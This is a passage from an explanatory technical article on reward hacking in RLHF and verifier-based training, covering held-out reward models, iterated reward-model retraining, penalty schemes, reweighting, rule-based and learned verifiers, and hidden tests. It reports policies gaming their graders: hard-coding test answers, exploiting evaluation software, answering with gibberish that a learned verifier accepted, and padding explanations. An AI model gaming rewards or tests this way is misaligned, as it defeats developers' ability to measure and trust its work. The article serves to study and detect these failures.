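| General aim, knows only the training model's error | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| General aim, knows a different error of each model | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| General aim, wrong about the held-out model, which takes off 0.5 for the result | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

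The test cannot distinguish the first two policies. It correctly shows that both have exploited the training reward model, but a policy that has no information about the held-out model's errors cannot exploit them yet, whatever its aim. If the developer then removes the exploit, the first policy may have no others, while the second will search for another.

In the third row, the gap is zero although the reward models share no errors, because the policy puts both exploits into every response. This assumes that neither reward model penalizes the exploit the other rewards. The earlier calculation assumed that the held-out model's own error, E_2, had no influence on which response won. That assumption fails if the policy uses information about that error to choose its responses, even if nobody has used the held-out model in training.

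The likelihood of the third row depends on where a policy could get such knowledge. Many papers describe reward models' preference for long answers, and language models have presumably read some of them. But errors common enough to appear in the literature are mostly shared across reward models, so a held-out model tends to miss them anyway. No paper describes an accidental bonus for "Okay" in a private reward model, so the policy could learn of it only from the model's scores or from text that describes the model. Developers can therefore protect a held-out reward model by keeping descriptions of its faults out of training data and prompts.

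A developer could also directly measure how readily a policy tries to please graders. Suppose the held-out model is known to overrate bulleted lists. The developer fine-tunes one copy of the policy on documents that say the grader favors such lists, and another on documents that say mathematicians do. If the held-out score rises by 0.6 points in the first copy and 0.1 in the second, about half a point comes from the policy's readiness to please graders rather than from the mention of lists. The developer has to discard both copies afterwards, because the first has learned how to exploit the held-out model and the second has at least learned to use more lists.

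## Replacing the reward model during training

If a held-out reward model gives a policy low scores, the developer could train the policy against that model instead. The new model's errors differ from those of the old training reward model, so some of the old exploits would no longer raise the score. But the policy can learn to exploit the new model's errors too, and the developer no longer has a held-out model to detect this. Repeated replacement may reduce exploitation or only swap old exploits for new ones, depending on which preferences each new reward model learns from and which policy is then trained against it.

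### Weekly retraining at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early large-scale attempt to replace the reward model during training. Anthropic's reward models became less reliable at high scores, which Bai and colleagues attributed to a shortage of high-scoring responses in the preference data. So about once a week, they had crowdworkers talk to their best policy, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models on the combined data. They then trained new policies against these reward models instead of continuing to train the previous ones.

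Crowdworkers preferred the resulting policy to one trained only on the older data. But its training also used about 20% more comparisons and better settings, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment on helpfulness. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of early models' replies, and another on the same number drawn equally from early models, models that used a reward model to pick the best of several replies, and the weekly policies. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the one based on the mixture. The improvement therefore came from which replies people had compared rather than how many.

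The experiment did not measure how much either policy exploited its reward model. Crowdworkers both supplied the preferences and judged the result, so any mistaken taste they shared would have counted in the mixture's favour. Even with weekly retraining, crowdworkers' comparisons of snapshots showed that the policies improved by significantly less than their reward model predicted.

Progress also gets harder as the policies improve, because two good replies are harder to rank than a good one and a bad one. The final reward model, trained on all the data, agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of held-out pairs from the early models, 70% from the models that picked their best reply, and 67% from the weekly policies.

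New comparisons also help only if the task lets raters show what a better response looks like. Many of Anthropic's earlier policies gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users to see a therapist whenever they expressed displeasure. More data of the same kind would not have corrected this, because crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply for the harmlessness data. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid but very little about good answers to difficult requests. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply instead in future.

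### Training a new policy against an old reward model

When a reward model and a policy train together, the preference data consists of what that policy did during training, so the finished reward model may work for that policy but fail for another. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained game-playing agents this way in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. A rater, usually simulated, compared clips of play lasting about 1.7 seconds, and the reward model learned from the comparisons. The agent then trained on the reward model's scores, and the cycle repeated. They also froze some finished reward models and trained new agents against them. A new agent could fail even though the original agent had played well.

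McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, looked for the causes of such failures in simpler tasks, where they knew the true reward. In one task, HalfCheetah, a simulated robot learns to run. They kept the number of comparisons the same but varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million time steps. The longer the original policy trained, the better it ran, but the worse a new policy did when trained from scratch against the finished reward model.

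The preference data may explain this result. With 8 million steps, the original policy soon ran well, so nearly all the comparisons were between two good runs, while with 1 million steps they covered bad, middling and good runs. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model from the 8-million-step training learned to rank good runs but learned little about how a policy gets from falling over to running. A new policy starts out falling over, and the scores gave it poor guidance.

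In another task, the policy earns reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The original policies rarely visited the outer room, so the reward model had little data about it and sometimes gave places there a very high score by accident. Some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many earned close to no reward. Averaging five reward models removed these failures, because the models rarely gave accidental high scores to the same places. In these simpler tasks, it made no significant difference how long the original policy had trained, so the HalfCheetah result may not be general.

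A new policy can sometimes perform well on a reward function that was repaired using other policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that researchers corrected faulty reward functions and then trained new policies on them with different random seeds. The new policies were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when a new policy trained for much longer than the policies used during the repair. The researchers recommend training the new policy for the same number of steps as those policies.

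Language models are a milder case because a new policy usually starts from a model that already writes sensible text, rather than from random behaviour. But a reward model trained only on the latest policy's responses can still lose information about earlier exploits. Suppose raters in the second round reject replies that open with "Okay", and the next policy stops using the word. The third round's comparisons then contain almost no such replies, so a reward model trained on that round alone has almost no evidence against the word and might reward it again. Training on all three rounds keeps the second round's rejections in the data.

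### Four rounds in a simulation

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested several ways of replacing reward models. They took instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating RLHF, and used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the training reward models had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million.

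In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model marked the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model on the preferences and then trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy on 2,000 instructions held out from training. They ran four rounds and repeated nearly every variant with eight random seeds.

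The most successful variant pooled the preferences from all rounds and restarted the policy from the supervised model, which had been fine-tuned on written examples before any reinforcement learning. In this variant, the gap between the training score and the gold score narrowed with each round. The first-round policy's gold score turned negative once its KL divergence passed about 200, while fourth-round policies kept a positive score even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every variant.

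Two other ways of handling the data help explain the improvement. One used only the latest round's 1,000 preferences, and the other used 1,000 sampled equally from all the rounds so far. Both did much better in the fourth round than in the first with the same amount of data, so comparing the newer policies' responses must have helped, as in Anthropic's controlled experiment. Pooling, which had 4,000 preferences by the fourth round, did better still. The sampled set did only slightly better than the latest set, so most of pooling's advantage probably came from having more data rather than from mixing rounds. Forgetting old exploits does not seem to have been a serious problem, though four rounds may be too few for it to appear.

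The improvement may be smaller for a developer who starts with plenty of data. The first-round reward model was trained on only 1,000 comparisons, about half as many as Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do noticeably better than chance, so it was probably easy to exploit and to improve on.

Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old reward models. With the 70-million-parameter models, neither averaging the scores of all the reward models so far nor averaging their weights clearly beat using the newest model alone. With the larger models, using the average score or the lowest score gave results close to those from pooling the data. Keeping every reward model slows training, since each one has to score every response.

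Average scores can hide differences at the extremes, where a policy finds its exploits. The researchers therefore also compared the whole distribution of scores from the training and gold models. They rescaled each model's scores to an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

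Here a and a′ are scores that the training model gives to two different responses, and b and b′ are scores from the gold model. The function k measures how similar two scores are. It is 1 when they are equal and falls towards zero as they move apart. MMD is zero when the two distributions match. In every round, MMD fell at first and then rose as the policy moved far from its starting point. The rise was steepest in the first round.

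MMD does not account for which response got which score. If the gold model gives one story 1 and another −1, and the training model does the reverse, their score distributions are identical. The rescaling also removes any inflation of the average score. MMD can therefore supplement the comparison of average scores but cannot replace it.

Further rounds are not guaranteed to produce a stable reward model, meaning one that retraining would leave unchanged even after a policy had trained against it and raters had compared that policy's responses. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem showing that repeated retraining reaches a stable model, but it requires that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning often breaks that condition, since a small bonus for a word can lead the policy to use it in most replies. With human raters, a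 stable reward model could also still contain all the mistakes that raters consistently make.

### Restarting the policy or carrying it over

Restarting the policy from the supervised model in every round throws away the previous round's training. Wolf and colleagues compared this with two ways of keeping it. In one, each new round simply continued with the last policy. In the other, they moved only part of the way from the previous round's starting weights to its final weights:

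new starting weights = (1 − η) × old starting weights + η × old final weights

η is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the policy goes back to where the last round started, and at 1 it continues from where the last round ended.

Restarting was the most reliable method. Policies that continued directly did worst: they over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Restarted policies improved in every round with preferences sampled in the same way, so the data cannot explain the difference. Interpolated policies improved steadily on average but never quite matched restarted ones, and runs that had over-optimised badly did not recover.

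Wolf and colleagues blame a loss of entropy, which measures how varied a policy's responses are. Reinforcement learning compares responses that the policy writes. If a policy opens 60% of its replies with "Okay", sixteen replies to one prompt will almost always include some with the word and some without, so a new reward model that penalises the word can shift the policy away from it. If the policy opens 99% of its replies that way, all sixteen will begin with "Okay" about 85% of the time, and those groups contain no replies without the word to compare. If a policy uses a word with probability p, the average update to the log-odds of using it is proportional to p(1 − p). This is about 24 times smaller at 99% than at 60%, and about 240 times smaller at 99.9%, so a new reward model may penalise the exploit correctly and still have almost no effect.

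When the policy loses entropy, the next reward model also gets worse, because the policy's responses are less varied and few pairs of them show whether raters mind the exploit. Bai and colleagues worried about this too, and had crowdworkers talk to several snapshots of the policy at once, from different points in training and different weeks.

Entropy may not be the only cause, because by the fourth round a policy that had continued throughout had trained for 24,000 steps, while a restarted one had trained for 6,000. The KL penalty may also have made it harder for the continued policy to recover. When Wolf and colleagues interpolate, they measure the divergence from the new starting weights, so the penalty discourages the policy from moving away from its existing behavior. This probably mattered little in their runs, because with β at 0.0001 even a divergence of 200 gives a penalty of only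 0.02 points. It could matter more with a larger β.

Restarting also has a drawback, because each policy has only one round to improve and must relearn anything useful that the last policy learned. Wolf and colleagues suspect that interpolation could match or overtake restarting after more rounds, and interpolation did improve considerably with the larger reward models. They also stress stopping each round early if the policy will be carried over. That makes sense if low entropy is the main problem, because a policy that still varies its responses can still unlearn a habit.

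### Retraining on exploits that are already known

Baldo and colleagues, whose counselling policy kept saying "Okay", offer an alternative to replacing the reward model. Their method, Dynalize, leaves it in place and adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses with their scores, and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to be rewarding. It can add at most one penalty each time, written as a short description of the habit. A smaller language model then checks every response against the list, and the policy receives

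reward = reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

A penalty is removed from the list once none of the sampled responses trigger it. The researchers trained policies with and without the penalties and scored them on outside benchmarks graded by other language models.

| Task | Training | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (1 to 6) | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
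| Counselling (1 to 6) | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories (0 to 100) | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories (0 to 100) | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The model that wrote the penalties also scored both benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize. But when two other models scored the same counselling conversations, Dynalize's lead was larger with one and about the same with the other. Its largest gain, 1.14 points, was on the criterion for repetitive and formulaic replies. Gains on the other four criteria were between 0.19 and 0.35. About half of the overall gain therefore came from this one criterion, and the rest came from higher scores for the counselling itself.

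In these runs, the policy kept training after the reward changed, but it still dropped most of its habits. Openings with "Okay" spread just as they had without penalties until a penalty for them was added to the list. The penalties probably arrived while the policy still wrote enough replies without each habit, which would fit the entropy explanation.

Baldo and colleagues then tested whether a better reward model would make the penalties unnecessary. They took counselling replies from training and, for each prompt, looked for one that triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter. They paired it with a reply to the same prompt that triggered at least one penalty, and labelled the unpenalised reply as preferred. This gave about 15,000 pairs, which they added to the original 30,000 or so before training a new reward model. The new model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, compared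 with 78.48% for the old one.

A new policy trained against this reward model behaved much like the old policy. Its benchmark score rose and then fell while its reward-model score kept rising. When the researchers trained another policy with Dynalize on top of the new reward model, the method found 15 habits, which they describe as mostly different from the original 20.

That description seems too favorable. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears word for word on both lists, and at least five more of the new habits closely resemble old ones, including repeating the patient's words before asking a question and offering a menu of possible answers. Some of the old exploits therefore persisted despite 15,000 pairs aimed at them. It is hard to say how strongly they persisted, because a language model wrote the descriptions in both lists, and similar descriptions may refer to different habits.

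Other habits do look new, such as replying with only a word or two ("Night."). Many of the original penalties were for padding, so the preferred replies in the new pairs were probably shorter on average, and the new reward model may have learned to score replies highly just for being short. The penalties still applied during this run could also have pushed the policy towards short replies.

Retraining may have achieved so little because of how the pairs were built. No psychologist judged them, and every preferred reply had a high score from the old reward model. If that model overrated a trait that was not on the penalty list, the trait would tend to appear in the preferred replies, and the new model would learn it again. New comparisons by psychologists could have corrected errors that nobody had yet described. The experiment is therefore better evidence against patching a reward model one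 exploit at a time than against retraining it on new human preferences.

Baldo and colleagues did not score the old policy with the new reward model. Doing so would have shown whether the new model had learned to reject the original exploits. Low scores would have meant that retraining had worked and the new policy had found other errors, while high scores would have meant that the new pairs had changed the reward model very little. Test accuracy doesn't show which happened, because a habit that is rare in the test pairs hardly affects it.

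Another experiment gave the reward model more of the conversation. In ordinary training, it scored a single reply to a conversation from the dataset. In this experiment, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each one with the policy's earlier replies in its input. It could in principle have penalised a fourth "Okay" in a row. The benchmark score still rose and then fell, and some of the same exploits appeared.

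### Reweighting old preferences

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model without collecting any new preferences. A reward model with limited capacity cannot be accurate everywhere, so it does best on the kinds of responses that are common in its training data. The starting policy wrote those responses, and the current policy writes different ones. Ackermann and colleagues therefore give more weight to the old pairs that the current policy would be more likely to write. For a pair of responses a and b to the same prompt, the weight is

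w = [P_now(a) × P_now(b)] / [P_start(a) × P_start(b)]

where P_now and P_start are the probabilities of writing the response under the current policy and the starting policy. If the current policy is three times as likely to write a and twice as likely to write b, the pair counts six times. The researchers prove that, with unlimited data, this gives the best reward model of its kind for the current policy's responses. Ordinary training does not, however many old pairs it uses.

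With limited data, the weights can become extreme. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each token in a 100-token response becomes 10% more likely, the whole response becomes nearly 14,000 times more likely. A pair of such responses would have a weight of about 190 million, and the rest of the data would have almost no effect. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest weight.

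The language-model experiments deal with this by raising each weight to the power of 0.001, which turns the weight of 190 million into 1.02 and a weight of one in a trillion into 0.97. Large weights are also limited in another way, and the remaining correction is very slight.

In a simulation with an 8-billion-parameter gold model, a 1-billion-parameter policy's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning and 73.6% with the new method, averaged over three seeds. Both policies trained on 300,000 samples. Larger policies gained about as much or more, but gains on a chatbot task were only about three or four percentage points.

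Much of the improvement came from another change Ackermann and colleagues made. After each retraining, they measured the KL penalty from the most recent policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further overall. They tested this change separately, with one seed per variant.

| Training method | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
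| New KL reference, original reward model | 67.5% |
| New KL reference, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| New KL reference, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

About two thirds of the total gain appears without any change to the reward model. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty also helped, but less than the full method. The remaining third of the gain, four points, is less certain because results for ordinary training varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Retraining might also help regardless of the weights, by replacing some errors specific to the old model with new ones. The comparison does not include a reward model retrained with equal weights, which would test this.

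The method keeps training the same policy each time it switches reward models, which worked badly for Wolf and colleagues. It probably worked here because the KL penalty was much stronger, with a β of 0.05 instead of 0.0001, so the policy's outputs were less likely to lose variety before each switch. The two β values are only roughly comparable because the studies' reward scales differ.

Reweighting cannot add judgements that raters never made, so if none of the old pairs contained a galactic story, the reward model still won't learn how readers feel about such stories. It also doesn't correct the raters' mistakes. Reweighting suits a developer who cannot afford new labels and whose old pairs still resemble what the policy writes. Once the policy has picked up a habit that doesn't appear in those pairs, the developer needs new comparisons.

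### A held-out model for every round

Replacing the reward model lets a policy train further before its quality falls. Wolf and colleagues' fourth-round policies stayed useful at divergences where the first-round policy had collapsed. But the developer still has to find the new limit and cannot rely on the last round's result, which measured how a different policy exploited a different reward model.

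An old held-out reward model is not enough to test whether the policy exploits a new training reward model. If the old model's preference data was also used to train the new one, the two now share errors that only one of them used to have. Pooling old and new preference data makes this likely, although it also produced the best training reward models in the simulation. If the developer kept the old data out of training, the held-out model is still independent, but its raters never judged the kinds of outputs the new policy tends to produce.

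The developer can instead divide every round's comparisons, keeping all the comparisons from one conversation in the same set. Suppose each round brings 10,000 new comparisons, of which the developer holds out 2,000. By the fourth round, the training reward model can learn from 32,000 comparisons and the held-out one from 8,000, and both sets include responses from recent policies. By Bai and colleagues' formula for helpfulness data, the held-out model will be about two percentage points less accurate because it has a quarter as many comparisons. Part of the train-test gap will come from this difference in dataset size, so the developer has to allow for it before treating the gap as evidence of exploitation.

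Each time the developer replaces the reward model, they can also test the last round's policy with little extra work, by scoring it with the new model before any policy trains against that model. The last round's policy was not trained against the new model, so a low score suggests that the old model was overrating it, and the responses whose scores drop most from the old model to the new one show where. A reward model trained on both old and new comparisons repeats some of the old model's accidental errors, so for a stricter test the developer can train a separate model on the new comparisons alone. Once the next policy starts training against the new reward model, that model's scores no longer provide an independent check on the policy, and only comparisons that the developer set aside can provide one.

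## Why verifiers are preferred to learned graders

Developers who replace a reward model have to collect new comparisons and hold some back for the next test, but a verifier requires neither. Because a verifier's criterion is fixed, it does not inherit errors from preference data, and developers can read its code and fix its mistakes. It also applies the same rule to bizarre responses as to ordinary ones, whereas a reward model has to extrapolate. If all this is true, a policy should be able to train against a verifier for much longer before a higher score stops indicating better work. This argument is mostly right for mathematical answers and weaker for code judged by tests.

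### What developers have done

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model's score with a reward of 10 if a program finds the answer correct and 0 if it doesn't. The training set had 7,473 school mathematics problems, 7,500 competition problems and 14,973 instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum length. In a side experiment on the school problems, the policy did better with these rewards alone than when a reward model's scores were added to them.

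The Chinese company DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) because it had seen policies exploit neural reward models during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining those reward models would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps with one reward for correct answers and another for putting its reasoning between the required tags. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

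The finished model, R1, also had to handle ordinary requests. DeepSeek had no verifier for these, so it trained reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that more steps with them might lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek shows a run in which the helpfulness reward rose while the policy got worse at programming contests. This is limited evidence of exploitation, because a policy could become more helpful in conversation while losing some programming ability.

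According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek still uses verifiers or test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it has dropped conventional reward models, and the policy itself grades responses using rubrics.

### How often verifiers are wrong

Even when the criterion is fixed, somebody has to write a program that applies it. The same number can be written in many forms, and a rule-based verifier recognises only the forms its rules cover.

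*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based verifiers on mathematical answers from a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o labelled the answers as correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed closely with human ones. When the verifiers accepted an answer, they were right over 99% of the time, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers. They rejected about 22% on one difficult dataset and more than 40% in general science. They rejected more correct answers from stronger policies, because those policies solved problems whose answers were harder to match.

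*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares a rule-based verifier with a language model judge on 500 answers to competition problems.

| Grader | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based verifier | 52 | 0 |
| Language model | 81 | 168 |

The rule-based verifier rejected 0.028672 because the answer key gave the same number as 448/15625. The language model accepted a solution that miscopied the problem and left its answer boxes empty. It also rejected 81 correct answers, so at most 419 of the 500 answers were wrong, and it accepted at least 40% of the wrong ones. *TinyV* (2025) traces rule-based verifiers' false rejections mainly to ordinary words in the response or the answer key.

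False rejections slow training down but rarely push it in the wrong direction. Suppose a verifier accepts a fraction f of wrong answers and rejects a fraction g of correct ones, however the policy writes them. A correct answer then earns 1 − g on average and a wrong one earns f, so the advantage of being correct is

(1 − g) − f = 1 − f − g

With f close to 0 and g at 0.14, a correct answer still earns 0.86 more than a wrong one.

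In practice, a verifier's errors depend on how the policy writes its answer. If a verifier always rejects decimals, the policy learns to write fractions, which does no harm, but if it always accepts empty boxes, the policy learns to leave them empty. On a hard problem, a single false acceptance can strongly reinforce a mistake. Suppose a policy writes sixteen wrong answers and the verifier accepts one. Group relative policy optimization usually divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, which puts the accepted answer at about +3.9 and the other fifteen at about −0.26.

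### Repairing a verifier with a learned grader

Developers can improve a rule-based verifier by writing more rules, but this takes time and the rules will still reject some correct answers. Huang and colleagues instead had a small language model re-examine the answers that the rules rejected. A policy with 7 billion parameters averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks after training with this combination, compared with 55.0% after training with the rules alone. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also reports that a strong language-model verifier becomes very important when answers are harder to check.

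Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model to judge answers more accurately. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it found 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of those it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But after about 450 training iterations with this verifier, the policy's reward rose sharply, and the share of its answers that GPT-4o judged correct later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long gibberish. GPT-4o played much the same role here as a held-out reward model would.

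The policy exploited neither the small model in its original form nor xVerify, a learned verifier that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. With xVerify, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's figure throughout. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chance to influence the verdict. When they tested each verifier with planted tricks, at most 1.1% of the tricks in any main category succeeded against either version of xVerify.

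However, results on these planted tricks did not reliably predict what happened in training. The original small model accepted gibberish 20.8% of the time and the fine-tuned version only 10.6%, yet the policy used gibberish to exploit the fine-tuned version, not the original. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the original model's weaknesses. Chance may also have mattered, since training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy happens to produce it.

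### Unusual responses and unchecked qualities

The rules alone would have rejected "{" and the gibberish, because neither equals the known answer. The clearest advantage of a fixed rule over a learned grader is that it can reject such responses even if nobody foresaw them.

But the verifier checks only the final answer. On a question with four options, sixteen random guesses will include a correct one 99% of the time, and the verifier gives that guess the same reward as a correct answer reached by careful reasoning. A reward model could score each reasoning step instead, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a policy can learn to write steps that only look correct.

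A policy can also perform poorly on qualities that no rule covers. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, since the verifier did not penalize either. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In an experiment with a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered the model's coding performance.

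### How long training can run

Baldo and colleagues' counselling policy and R1-Zero both trained on 512 responses per step. The counselling policy was already getting worse by step 200, while R1-Zero's accuracy was still rising after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled its maximum response length. DeepSeek also reset the KL penalty's reference model to the latest policy every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move far from its starting point. The runs differ in task, model size and much else, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is hard to dismiss when R1-Zero kept improving for over 40 times as many steps.

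A verifier does not prevent overfitting, though. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a policy to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification. The average reward on validation problems peaked at 0.581 at step 430 and fell to 0.539 by the end of the run, when the training reward had reached 0.752. The same verifier scored both sets of problems, so an exploit that worked everywhere would have raised both rewards, and overfitting is the more likely explanation for the gap. The policy went through its training problems 13 times, whereas R1-Zero went through its roughly 208,000 questions only 1.6 times. That difference may explain R1-Zero's long run as much as the verifier does.

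A correct verdict also doesn't protect abilities that the verifier doesn't measure. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, average scores across all benchmarks usually fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. Some policies with 8 billion parameters reached 89.4% on the school mathematics problems but tended to do worse on other benchmarks. The final version scored 87.6% on the mathematics problems, up from 84.3% before this stage, while its safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The verifier was still measuring mathematics correctly, so this failure differs from the one in counselling.

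### Exploiting test suites

A programming problem usually has many correct solutions, so developers run each program on sample inputs and check the outputs. If a test suite for a sorting function contains twenty lists, a program that stores the twenty sorted lists would pass without sorting anything. The policies trained by Khalifa and colleagues hard-coded answers in this way.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on leading models that exploited visible tests or the evaluation software instead of doing the task. The paper notes that such cases don't show how common the behaviour is. Ordinary mistakes can get past tests too. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, in which 28.5% of the tasks accepted an incorrect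 fix.

A proof covers every input, so hard-coding answers to test cases doesn't help. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports that training with a proof-based reward raised a policy's score on held-out Dafny problems from 66.1% to 93.5%. The policy also improved on three sets of problems it had never trained on, including one in an unfamiliar proof language. But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and a policy that can weaken the specification can prove something trivial. The researchers added an integrity audit that overrides the verifier, presumably to catch this.

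### Which errors do the damage

Arunkumar and colleagues compared different verifier errors in a setting where they could calculate the true score exactly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to explain why a computer system's rules allow or block a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the destination. The researchers checked all 124,416 combinations of feature values to find which features determined each decision. The true score is highest when an explanation names exactly those features. The policy started with a true score of 0.731 and trained for 150 steps against each verifier.

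| Verifier | What it gets wrong | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features, if those named are enough to fix the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall | Ignores irrelevant features, if the relevant ones are there | 0.692 |
| Outcome | Ignores the reasons and checks only "allow" or "block" | 0.714 |
| Noisy | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
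| Out of date | Lacks one of the system's rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model | Misjudges some of the features named | 0.865 |

Where a row has two scores, they come from two random seeds. The sufficiency and recall verifiers rewarded padding, and with the sufficiency verifier the policy learned to name about eight features even when only three mattered. With the outcome verifier, nearly every response contained the right decision and earned the same reward, so the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

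The out-of-date and coarse verifiers did little or no harm. They often gave the wrong score, but they ranked explanations nearly correctly, and the training algorithm only compares responses within a group. The language-model judge did no measurable harm either, but it was tested in only one run. That run's 150 steps may be too few for an exploit to appear, since the one Huang and colleagues saw took about 450.

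Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if on average it scores responses above their true value, and pessimistic if it scores them below. To compare the two, they estimated how often each verifier prefers the worse of two explanations and multiplied this by the share of steps that changed the policy. For the same value of this product, optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. Repeating the experiment with different software and hardware gave a ratio of 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The damage was also much smaller in the repeat runs. The policy lost between 0.02 and 0.10 points with the sufficiency verifier, compared with 0.22 originally, and the researchers could not find out why.

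The adjustment makes pessimistic errors look milder than they were. The noisy verifier's scores were too low on average, but it did about as much total damage as the sufficiency verifier. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite an experiment with random errors on school mathematics, in which false rejections did more harm than false acceptances.

Optimistic errors are more worrying because they are harder to notice. At the end of training, the noisy verifier gave the policy average scores of 0.52 and 0.35, well below the true ones, which would prompt a developer to investigate, whereas the sufficiency verifier gave almost 1.0. Testing on new material did not necessarily expose the padding either. On real access rules, the policy that padded its explanations got the highest overall score, 0.779, because naming nearly every feature lowers the score only slightly there. The problem showed up only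 when missing and superfluous features were scored separately.

### Hidden tests

For code, developers can use hidden tests, which they keep out of both the prompt and the reward, to look for exploits. Hidden tests serve as a check on the training tests, just as a held-out reward model serves as a check on the training reward model. If a policy's programs pass the training tests much more often than the hidden ones, the policy has probably learned something specific to the training tests. Hidden tests must not affect the reward, even if the policy cannot read them, because training would then favour any program that happens to pass them.

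Suppose that before training, 40% of a policy's programs pass the training tests and 36% pass both the training tests and a set of hidden tests. After training, 80% pass the training tests and 48% pass both. The policy has improved, but the share of programs passing the training tests that also pass the hidden tests has dropped from 90% to 60%. The 90% is a baseline, since the hidden tests may be harder than the training tests.

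Hidden tests can share errors with the training tests, just as reward models can share errors with each other. If neither set includes an empty list, both will accept a program that crashes only on empty lists. Splitting a suite at random usually leaves such a gap in both halves, so it is better to have someone else write the hidden tests or to generate unusual inputs automatically. Hidden tests also become less reliable if developers keep using the results to choose between policies.

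In other respects, hidden tests are better than a held-out reward model. A low held-out score shows only that two reward models disagree, but if a test is correct, a single failure proves that the program is wrong. Pass rates need no rescaling. Adding tests can never let more wrong programs through, because a program has to pass them all, whereas averaging more reward models does not remove the errors they share. If a faulty program fails on one random input in ten, ten independent tests will catch it 65% of the time, and 22 will catch it 90% of the time. Once developers find an exploit, they can often add a test that rules it out. Baldo and colleagues had much less success when they retrained their reward model to reject known exploits.

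Any additional test might be wrong, though, and reject correct programs. A policy that can tamper with the testing software might also defeat both sets of tests at once, so developers should run the hidden tests somewhere that the policy's programs cannot alter.

### Tasks without a verifier

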